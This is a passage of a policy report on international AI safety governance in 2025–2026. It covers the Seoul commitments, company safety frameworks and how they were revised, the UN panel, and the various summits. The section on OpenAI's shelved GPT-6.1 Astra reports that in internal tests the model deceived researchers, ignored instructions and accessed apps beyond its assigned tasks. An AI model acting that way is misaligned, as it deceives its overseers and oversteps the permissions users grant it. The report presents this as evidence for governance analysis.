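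The framework is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell how much of CAISI's work went into it. Semafor reported that it would probably mirror evaluations that were already under way, many of which CAISI had conducted. Companies had also grown used to handing models to the government, which may have made a 30-day review easier to accept. But the NSA has its own expertise in hacking and might have set up a similar process without CAISI.

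CAISI also describes itself on its page as leading "unclassified evaluations" of national security risks. Unclassified work is normally the easiest to publish, and a civilian standards body is better placed to publish than an intelligence agency. If the centre leads only the unclassified tests and can't release the results, it has lost much of its distinctive value, even if its staff are as capable as before.

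CAISI may also lose contact with other countries. It remains in the Network, but its instructions to resist foreign regulation and "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards give it little reason to help another government hold back an American model. Conner asks whether the unpublished framework prevents companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's institute could lose early access to most of the leading models, however large its budget. The British institute tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July, but that does not settle the question, because the White House had not yet finished the framework.

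## Have companies kept the Seoul commitments?

Twelve of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments have published a safety framework, including most of the leading developers. But the frameworks are mostly vague, and later versions often promise less than earlier ones. In February 2026 Anthropic, which had published the first framework, dropped its promise to pause. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of a model that had done badly in safety tests. Companies promised roughly this in Seoul, but it is not clear that OpenAI's framework was the reason for the cancellation.

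### What the companies promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in an online archive of policy documents, lists three outcomes. The first is that companies identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models. Each company agrees to set thresholds at which a severe risk "would be deemed intolerable" unless the company reduces it, and to describe what it will do if a model reaches one. If nothing can bring the risk below the threshold, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". According to a note at the end, it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

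The second outcome is accountability, which mainly means giving people inside the company the job and the resources to carry out the first. The third is transparency, which means telling the public how the company is doing all this, sharing more detail with its home government, and explaining what part outsiders play in checking it. Each company's safety framework, due before the Paris summit, was meant to show how it had met these commitments.

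The text names nobody to check compliance and sets no penalty. It also lets companies change their approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", as long as they publicly explain the changes and their reasons. The promise not to develop or deploy is in paragraph IV, and nobody has the authority to settle whether companies can revise it. On a literal reading, they can if they do so openly. On a stricter reading, they may change their methods but must still keep risks below the thresholds.

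### Who signed and who published

The British government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that more organisations had joined the original sixteen by 7 February 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, suggests that the newcomers were 01.AI, Magic, Minimax and Nvidia, which would bring the total to twenty.

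The dates in the table come from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), an Oxford Internet Institute study that collected the public versions of every framework up to September 2026. The last two rows follow METR.

| Company | First framework | Ready for Paris (10–11 February 2025)? | Latest version found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Yes | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Yes | Version 2, April 2025 |
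| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | Yes | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
| Naver | June 2024 | Yes | Version 2.0, July 2026 |
| Magic | July 2024 | Yes | The first |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | Yes | Version 2, April 2026 |
| G42 | 6 February 2025 | Yes | The first |
| Microsoft | 8 February 2025 | Yes | February 2026 |
| Amazon | 9 February 2025 | Yes | The first |
| xAI | 10 February 2025 | Only a draft | June 2026 |
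| Cohere | 11 February 2025 | On the second day | The first |
| Nvidia | 17 February 2025 | Six days late | The first |
| IBM, Samsung | Related documents only | In part | None |
| 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | None | No | None |

Not counting drafts, five companies published safety frameworks in the eight days before the Paris summit closed, so the deadline seems to have prompted them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before any company signed the Seoul commitments.

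The deadline had no effect on the last group. METR named the same six non-publishers in March 2025 and December 2025, and Zhu's collection from September 2026 still has only twelve developers. All three Chinese signatories are among the six. One of them, Zhipu, is now called Z.ai, and CAISI assessed its GLM-5.2 model. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed.

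Published counts differ because people count different things. "Sixteen" refers to the original signatories, "twenty" to the enlarged group, and "twelve" usually to the companies with a proper framework. Including the "similar documents" that METR (2025) says IBM and Samsung published brings that last count to fourteen. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report also gives twelve, but as the number of companies that published or updated a framework during 2025. By Zhu's dates, only ten of METR's twelve did so, because Magic and Naver had published in 2024 and made no substantive revision in 2025. The Report may have counted every framework in existence that year, or included companies like IBM and Samsung.

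### What the frameworks contain

A company could publish its policy on time but omit elements it had promised to include. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which elements appear in each of the twelve policies. Three are central to the Seoul text: thresholds for dangerous capabilities, conditions for halting a release, and conditions for halting development. The last column of the table gives the overall score from Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit.

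| Company | Thresholds | Halting release | Halting development | SaferAI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | 18% |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | 16% |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | 16% |
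| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | 10% |
| Cohere | No | No | No | 8% |

Only six of the twenty signatories had all three elements in December 2025, and Anthropic removed its pause commitment two months later. Cohere's framework barely addresses severe risks. According to METR, it covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code.

METR only records whether an element is present, while Stelling and colleagues tried to measure how much each company had committed to. They drew 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and divided them among four equally weighted areas: finding risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. They scored each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, giving "we may" a lower score than "we will". One researcher gave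 the initial scores in three areas and another in the fourth, and two more checked the scores for consistency.

The median company scored 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could choose to close much of the gap without inventing new methods. Companies did best on who decides whether a release goes ahead, where ten of the twelve scored at least 50%. They did very badly on some subjects that worried governments at Bletchley. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%, and companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

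These percentages do not measure compliance with the Seoul commitments. The SaferAI criteria include things the companies never promised, such as a dedicated risk officer and an internal audit team, and the researchers call their benchmark aspirational. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Rankings also depend on what the graders look at. AI Lab Watch, which considers wider safety practice, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

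One of their findings bears directly on Seoul, where companies agreed that it should be possible to tell whether a threshold has been crossed. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will accept. Companies use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" in their definitions without saying what would count as either. A company can hardly ever break a limit this vague, so outsiders cannot confirm that the company has kept to it.

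The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had earlier reached a similar verdict. According to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, the group rated each signatory and did find some strengths. For example, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had addressed biological weapons, cybersecurity and models that deceive their makers.

### Whether companies follow their own rules

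There is much less evidence on whether companies comply. The 2026 International AI Safety Report notes that outside checks remain limited because most frameworks are new, companies publish little, and there are no standard external audits.

The closest thing to a track record is how 16 companies have kept an older set of pledges, made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. Ten of the 16 also signed the Seoul commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored each company on its public conduct. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all scored at least 66%, while the remaining companies averaged 40.7%. If the Seoul commitments follow the same pattern, the large developers will keep them fairly well, but many of the smaller ones will not.

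xAI has the poorest record of the leading developers. What it published on the day of the deadline was a draft, and the final version took another six months. In July 2025, between the two, it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers normally report test results. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI had committed itself in its framework to sharing such results. They also cite an assessment that Grok 4's hacking ability exceeded thresholds in the February draft. Those thresholds were gone from the final version in August. Since a draft binds nobody, xAI could say that it broke no rule. But the order of events, with the model first and the rules afterwards, is the reverse of what the companies had agreed in Seoul.

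Unusually, Anthropic has listed its own failures. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, had omitted some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities from its tests, and in one area had not designed its tests to leave the required safety margin. It judged that all of these posed minimal risk, which is plausible for the three-day delay. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. Adjusting a new policy in this way is sensible, but it also shows how easily a company can respond to a breach by relaxing the rule.

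Outside checking may soon improve. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. The protocols for these assessments cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The publication protocol matters because none of the twelve companies in the SaferAI study had promised to let outside evaluators report without interference. The arrangement is a pilot, and OpenAI chose the assessors.

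### What the revisions changed

Seven of the twelve companies have revised their frameworks at least once. Zhu compared consecutive versions clause by clause, covering twelve pairs of documents and 710 commitments. Zhu counted a change if it altered who must do something, when, how firmly, how openly, in which cases or with what consequence. Of about 300 such changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document.

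That figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If every one of them counts as a strengthening, the weakenings fall to about 48% of all changes. The frameworks are getting longer, even as their existing commitments are being loosened. The method has a weakness, because Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for the first round of coding and for the reliability checks, and no other person coded the documents independently. There is no obvious sign that this favoured Anthropic, whose version 3.0 is one of the most weakened documents in the study.

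Some of the changed wording:

| Framework | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No training or deployment of catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards | No such promise |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "continue to enable external research and government access" | Third-party evaluation at OpenAI's discretion |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI research "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
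| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A safety case "will be updated" | It "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Meta, March 2025 | Covers models that match or exceed the frontier | Covers only models that exceed it |
| xAI, August 2025 | Outside teams test its safeguards | xAI "may also provide" outsiders with unredacted documents |
| xAI, June 2026 | Fewer than one dishonest answer in two on a test called MASK | A judgement of whether the risk is acceptable |

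Meta narrowed the scope of its framework with a small but significant edit. The Seoul signatories defined frontier AI as models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, and Meta deleted "match or", leaving only models that exceed them. It replaced the file without changing the version number.

The Seoul text allows revisions, but companies must explain them. Zhu checked whether a reader of each company's own account would learn of each change. The reader would find no hint of 30% of the changes. For another 34%, the reader would learn the general subject but not what had happened to the commitment. Counting both kinds of omission, companies passed over 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. This is the clearest breach of the Seoul text by any company that published a framework, because identifying it requires no judgement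 about risk. Google DeepMind announced its September 2025 revision and wrote that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, but the revision removed the only number from one of them.

Google DeepMind strengthened ten commitments and weakened six in the next version of its framework, in April 2026. Its framework was the only one in the SaferAI study to cover all four main kinds of risk.

### Anthropic drops the pause

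The rewrite that drew the most attention was version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, on 24 February 2026. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the Centre for the Governance of AI, the old policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. If a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause. Anthropic had called this a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

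Version 3.0 dropped that language. Anthropic still promises to keep its current safeguards for models that could help make chemical or biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. But more demanding safeguards, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign state stealing a model, are now "industry-wide recommendations". In exchange, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the overall danger from its models, including models in internal use that pose significant extra risk. It also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals it does not treat as binding.

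Anthropic gave two reasons for changing its policy. First, if it stopped while others carried on, it would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research, leaving less careful developers in the lead. Second, because reaching a threshold could trigger a very costly pause, the old policy gave the company an incentive to conclude that its models had not reached one. Firstpost quotes a company statement that blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

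The first reason has some force, but it was just as true in 2024. The second is more interesting because it applies to every framework with thresholds: the company that would lose money from a pause also interprets the test results. In February 2026 Anthropic admitted that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for AI that can do AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. It still concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, was below the threshold.

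The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers concluded Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now thought no company's safety commitments were worth anything. Williams and Freund were also critical at first but changed their minds. They had never expected Anthropic to pause, and an earlier version of the policy already had a footnote that let it lower its safeguards if competitors were not meeting similar standards. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They still worry that other companies will follow Anthropic in weakening their commitments without also adopting its reports.

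Whether Anthropic also broke its Seoul commitment depends on how the text is read. Anthropic explained the change publicly and at length, which is what the text requires of a company whose approach "may evolve". But anyone who takes the promise not to deploy as the core of the agreement will say that Anthropic broke it. Both positions are defensible, which is a fault in the Seoul text more than in Anthropic's policy. Later revisions to the policy made small improvements. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, though every company has that freedom and it is not a commitment to pause. Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, the power to request external review of a Risk Report.

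Other developers have built in similar conditions. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without equivalent protections. Google DeepMind can consider how much risk its model adds beyond that of models competitors have already released. Meta's critical threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible. Stelling and colleagues warn that when each company measures itself against the others, one company's lower standard becomes everyone's new baseline. They also report the industry's reply that a fixed standard puts a careful company at a disadvantage if a careless one ignores it.

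If the industry is right about this, companies can keep the Seoul promise only under a rule that applies to all of them. Williams and Freund draw that conclusion for Anthropic, and say it has done less to win stronger regulation than its own argument calls for. This weakens the channel view but doesn't refute it. The commitments have not restrained the companies much, but two years of trying to keep them has led one company to make a fairly specific case for a binding rule that it would have to obey.

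### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's conduct in the late summer of 2026 is the best evidence on the other side. It began with a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking, the highest in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI described both in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a post of 18 August, and said new safeguards were now guiding the pace of development. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the new monitoring added about 20% in computing costs and that the company was rewriting the framework.

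OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The framework requires stronger safeguards for a model at this level, even during development. OpenAI released the model that month as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger safeguards.

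Later in September OpenAI cancelled the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The Wall Street Journal reported that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, as summarised by Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. These faults are serious because the model's main improvement was meant to be working without human help.

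It is harder to say whether the framework caused the decision. The public explanation refers to the company's "safety and alignment standards", in the words of Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, and not to a threshold. The framework's thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI that improves itself, but not deception or overstepping instructions. The framework also makes OpenAI's leaders responsible for "all final decisions, including accepting residual risks". So they could probably have released the model without breaking their own rules.

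The framework may have influenced the decision indirectly. GPT-6.1 was a stronger version of a model that had already reached the Critical level for hacking, so it very likely reached that level too. The framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the danger from such a model, and safeguards are less effective if the model deceives the people who run them. The fault that OpenAI found would therefore have mattered more under the framework, even though the framework does not mention it. This explanation fits the timing, but OpenAI has not confirmed it. An ordinary commercial motive would also explain the decision, because customers do not want an agent that opens their apps without permission.

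GPT-6 Astra is better evidence than GPT-6.1 that a framework can affect what a company does, although it got less attention as a safety story. OpenAI named the threshold, said Astra had crossed it and tied the extra safeguards to that threshold. The outcome for GPT-6.1 was stricter and closer to what the companies promised in Seoul, but any link to a written rule is a guess. No one outside OpenAI had the power to require either outcome.

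### Whether governments have used the commitments

No government appears to have publicly invoked the commitments against a company since the Paris summit. Britain and South Korea announced them, but neither took on enforcing them, and the draft Paris statement no longer included the pledge to monitor progress. The British government's page on the commitments records only one update since May 2024, to add new signatories, and does not list which companies published a framework.

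The American government did not need Anthropic's promises when it used export controls against the company in June 2026. Laws that require safety frameworks have made more use of the frameworks companies have written. But no one has used the text of the Seoul commitments of May 2024 in this way, even in the simplest case, where a company signed, missed the deadline and published nothing. One such company is Mistral, the best-known AI developer in France, which hosted the summit that served as the deadline.

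## Where do governments now discuss the dangers of advanced AI?

Governments now discuss the dangers of advanced AI in several places, and no forum has taken over the role the summits had in 2023. The summit series continues, and it regained American and British support in New Delhi in February 2026 with a declaration that does not mention safety. The United Nations has created a scientific panel and a dialogue open to all its members, both of which the United States opposes. In November 2026 the UN also co-hosted a summit on AI safety in Barbados.

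### The New Delhi declaration

India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit and devoted much of it to uses of AI in farming, health care, education and government. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) puts attendance at about 600,000, including 22 heads of state or government.

The declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) has a section on each of seven themes. The section closest to safety, "Secure and Trusted AI", is two paragraphs long. In it, the signatories recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that enable innovation. The declaration contains the word "voluntary" ten times and does not contain "safety", "risk" or "harm".

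Singh and colleagues counted the references to AI safety in each summit's declaration and found 15 at Bletchley, 14 in Seoul, six in Paris and none in New Delhi. Word counts are a crude measure, but a change of name suggests that the New Delhi wording was chosen carefully. A working group at that summit proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of tools for testing AI systems, and the declaration welcomes a "Trusted AI Commons", which appears to be the same project.

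The declaration also omits the Report, the Network and the Seoul commitments. It takes note of an "International Network of AI for Science Institutions", but that is a separate project for pooling research capacity. The Report's absence is odd because India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had written a foreword to the new edition.

The official list of endorsers has 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported 88 countries and organisations two days after the summit, and *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (Global Government Forum, 2026) reported 89 countries and the EU. These counts are lower than the official one, so some governments probably signed late. China and Russia endorsed the text, as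 did the United States, Britain and three others of the six Bletchley countries missing from the Paris list. The sixth, Türkiye, did not endorse it.

Britain's decision to sign the New Delhi declaration is hard to reconcile with its reasons for refusing to sign in Paris. The declaration is no clearer about global governance than the Paris text, and its passage on security is about the security of AI systems, not national security. The simplest explanation is that Britain was willing to sign a vague text once the United States had no objection to it. But governments also sign summit texts to please the host, and Britain may have signed partly for that reason.

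The American signature is easier to explain because the declaration imposes no obligations. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* suggests that signing might show some openness to voluntary cooperation, even though the administration rejects binding international rules and new governing bodies.

### New pledges, and silence on the old ones

Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and India's Sarvam AI, signed a new set of promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They agreed to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their AI systems, which should help governments study the effects on jobs. They also agreed to improve testing in neglected languages and cultural settings. The testing promise has some bearing on safety, because the Network had found that safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English. Neither promise involves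 a threshold, a safety framework or a condition for holding back a model.

Stuart Russell told Nolan that it was a good sign to have any commitments at all, and that he hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute was less pleased, saying that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that none of it reached the official outcome. Some of the discussion took place in a hotel, as in Paris. According to LatestLY's *AISC, DGA Group Convene Industry Leaders to Address Frontier AI Safety*, company, finance and government representatives met there hours after Vaishnaw announced the pledges, and Cyrus Hodes of the safety group AISC welcomed the pledges but pressed for more.

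The summit therefore did nothing with the Seoul commitments, which the Paris signatories had at least "noted". Partnership on AI, a non-profit, promises in *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* to track progress on the commitments from all four summits, including Seoul. If it follows through, it will do the monitoring that the Paris hosts dropped from an early draft.

### Geneva in 2027 and the Emirates in 2028

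Switzerland will host the fifth summit at the Palexpo exhibition centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use", so the programme mentions safety again. The Swiss president announced in New Delhi that the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028 (Swissinfo, 2026), and Abu Dhabi's Aletihad confirmed this. Japan has also expressed interest in hosting a later summit, according to the Global Network Initiative.

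The Geneva summit will take place sixteen months after New Delhi, the longest gap in the series so far; Bletchley and Seoul were six months apart. Governments can use summits this far apart to set a direction, but not to respond to a new model or an accident.

*Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (Swiss Federal Council, 2026) puts the cost of the main event at about six million Swiss francs. The government chose Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, to lead the preparations. Four months earlier, Singh and colleagues had suggested that Switzerland start a discussion about a CERN-like institution to audit AI models for countries that cannot afford their own testing. Gianotti's appointment makes the idea a little easier to imagine, but the Swiss government has not proposed such an institution.

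In his speech *From New Delhi to Geneva*, Schneider (2026), the Swiss ambassador responsible for the summit, promised to build on all four earlier meetings. He also argued that no single institution could govern AI. He compared AI to engines, which countries regulate through thousands of separate technical, legal and social norms for vehicles, machines, roads and drivers. The comparison works well for the many uses of AI, but less well for the dangers of frontier models, which come from a few companies and cross borders immediately. His example of aeroplanes fits those dangers better, since he notes that countries have harmonised their rules for planes more than for cars.

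### The UN's scientific panel

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the Paris statement had endorsed. The panel must publish a yearly assessment of research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, according to the UN press summary *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. About 70 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

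The American representative had demanded the recorded vote and called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". China's representative wanted the panel to focus on helping countries build their own capacity. Britain's representative said the panel's legitimacy would depend on its independence and rigour, and asked the members to publish their rules for writing reports and handling disagreement.

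The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its preliminary report on 1 July. The report's central warning, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), highlights two other findings from the report: the length of software task that AI agents can complete was doubling every four to seven months, and the United States held roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, while China held roughly 15%.

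Yoshua Bengio chairs the Report and co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The two differ mainly in how much they cover and who backs them.

| | The Report | The UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | From the governments invited to Bletchley | From a General Assembly resolution |
| Selection | The chair picks the writers, and governments nominate advisers | The Secretary-General recommends 40 members, and the Assembly appoints them |
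| Scope | Emerging risks at the frontier of AI | Benefits, risks and effects of AI, in seven domains |
| Term | No published end date | Members serve until February 2029 |
| State backing | 29 countries with a nominee, but not the United States | 117 votes in favour, with the United States against |
| Policy recommendations | The rules forbid them | The co-chairs chose not to make any |

Each body faces a different funding risk. The Report depends on Britain for its secretariat. The panel belongs to the UN, and President Trump has told officials to leave several international bodies and sharply cut funding for others, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*.

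Bengio's role in both bodies raises the question of whether the UN is continuing the Report, duplicating it or replacing it. The UN panel plainly duplicates some of the Report, and describes the same evidence dilemma. The experts whom Tanner and colleagues brought together in July also noticed that the two shared concerns, including biological threats, jobs and personal autonomy, and that both found gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before release.

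Still, Bengio justified the Report's narrower scope partly by pointing to the UN panel, so he seems to intend that the Report can cover frontier models in detail for governments with testing institutes, while the panel gives a broader account to every government, including many that were never invited to the Bletchley summit. The panel looks unlikely to replace the Report while the Report has a subject of its own, but this would become more likely if Britain stopped paying for the Report's secretariat.

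Bengio's presence in both bodies helps them avoid contradicting each other, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence, since the same scientist helped shape both. Readers who distrust his judgement will not find the UN version more convincing. Tanner and colleagues list a Tech Policy Press commentary, published a week after the preliminary report, which argued that the report did not establish independence.

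### A dialogue of 193 countries

The General Assembly also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues call it the first international AI forum to include all 193 member states. China and the United States both attended, but the United States sent only a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. Sending anyone was a small concession, since the American representative at the UN had called both the panel and the Dialogue an overreach.

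Safety was one of four themes. In the more than 1,500 written submissions received during the preparations, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Capacity-building is a reasonable first priority for governments without computing power or trained staff. Their ranking also means that a forum where every country has an equal voice won't necessarily spend most of its time on catastrophic risks.

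The co-chairs of the first session reported in their summary that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, seven weeks before the Geneva summit. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that the second session's co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, have a harder task than the first pair. They must hold talks among governments to "agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The result will feed into a UN review of digital policy in September 2027.

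South Korea, a former summit host, links the Dialogue to the summits. The Dialogue's future is uncertain, however, because the Assembly had authorised only one more session, as participants in the Brookings discussion pointed out. Swiss officials have said they want to make the summit series more permanent without duplicating the Dialogue, but neither forum is currently guaranteed to continue for long.

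### Barbados and the call for a framework

The government of Barbados and the UN held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November 2026. More than 250 representatives of governments, technology companies, AI safety bodies, universities and civil society attended, according to the Xinhua report *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026). The summit was therefore closer in size to the one at Bletchley than to the one in New Delhi.

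UN Secretary-General António Guterres used the occasion to call for a multilateral framework for managing AI's risks. He said that governments too often "are playing catch-up" and that AI was causing "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a reprint of a UN News story. He asked member states to develop the framework within a year, with "independent, credible oversight", according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

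Under the proposal, countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Guterres also wanted comparable evaluations, common terms, and openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another. The Network has worked on comparable evaluations since 2024, so a UN testing regime could adopt its methods or compete with them.

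The summit's written outcome was more modest than his speech. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) describes a "Call to Action" for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips. Mia Mottley, the Barbadian prime minister, said participants had urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control. She argued that safety and inclusion were inseparable, because a country that cannot understand or regulate AI systems cannot protect its people. If she is right, the governments and other groups that made submissions to the Dialogue are less divided than they appear.

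The call is not binding, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026. His successor would have to take it up, and member states would have to negotiate. Negotiations have some support, since the leaders of more than 30 countries called in September for mandatory testing and a possible new institution. But the United States, which has most of the leading developers, opposes UN governance of AI.

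### What the United States will accept

In February 2026, the American government declined to back the Report, voted against the UN panel, published the Network's points of agreement and endorsed the New Delhi declaration. None of the four would have bound it, so a dislike of binding rules cannot explain the difference. The Report and the panel assess AI's dangers, while the two texts it accepted hardly mention severe ones. Four decisions are not many, and American diplomats based their objection to the panel on the UN's mandate. Still, the pattern suggests that a non-binding format may not be enough to bring the United States back to discussing catastrophic risk.

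At New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, rejected centralised oversight of AI and encouraged other countries to build on American technology. Singh and colleagues report that the United States, in its statement there, strongly opposed any mechanism for global governance of AI. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already criticised many international efforts for promoting burdensome regulation and "vague ‘codes of conduct’", or for having come under the influence of Chinese companies.

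Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, described a possible exception at the start of June 2026. He told an audience at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", but that officials were discussing the benefits of coordinating with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure, and deepfakes. The administration had not decided how to proceed.

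Cyberattacks are one of the severe risks the Report covers, so agreement on them would be worth having. But Helberg's list leaves out biological weapons and loss of control. Cooperation on what he called "real-world harms" may also start only after a harm has occurred, whereas the Bletchley participants wanted to identify dangers in advance.

### The G7 and the two rival clubs

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies that includes the United States, met at Évian in France from 15 to 17 June 2026. The French hosts invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and Salesforce to a working lunch with the leaders. According to Tanner and colleagues, the AI discussions centred on supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. The leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online. None of their texts mentioned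 the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's scheme for companies to report on how they manage AI risks, although its members had updated the scheme a month earlier.

China is not in the G7, and the United States and China are each also building their own group of countries. The American group, Pax Silica, aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals and had 24 signatories by the end of June. In July, 29 countries, none of them Western, signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese project with a planned headquarters in Shanghai. Participants in the Brookings discussion doubted that the Chinese organisation involved clear commitments, and several also questioned what Pax Silica had to offer.

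| Forum | United States | China | Place of severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Endorsed the New Delhi text | Endorsed the New Delhi text | Mostly side events |
| UN Global Dialogue | Objects, but sent an adviser | Takes part | Within one of four themes |
| The Report | Declined to back the 2026 edition | Has a nominee | The main subject |
| The Network | Member | Not a member | Testing methods, mostly for capabilities |
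| G7 | Member | Not a member | Incident sharing |
| Pax Silica | Leads it | Not a member | Outside its main purpose |
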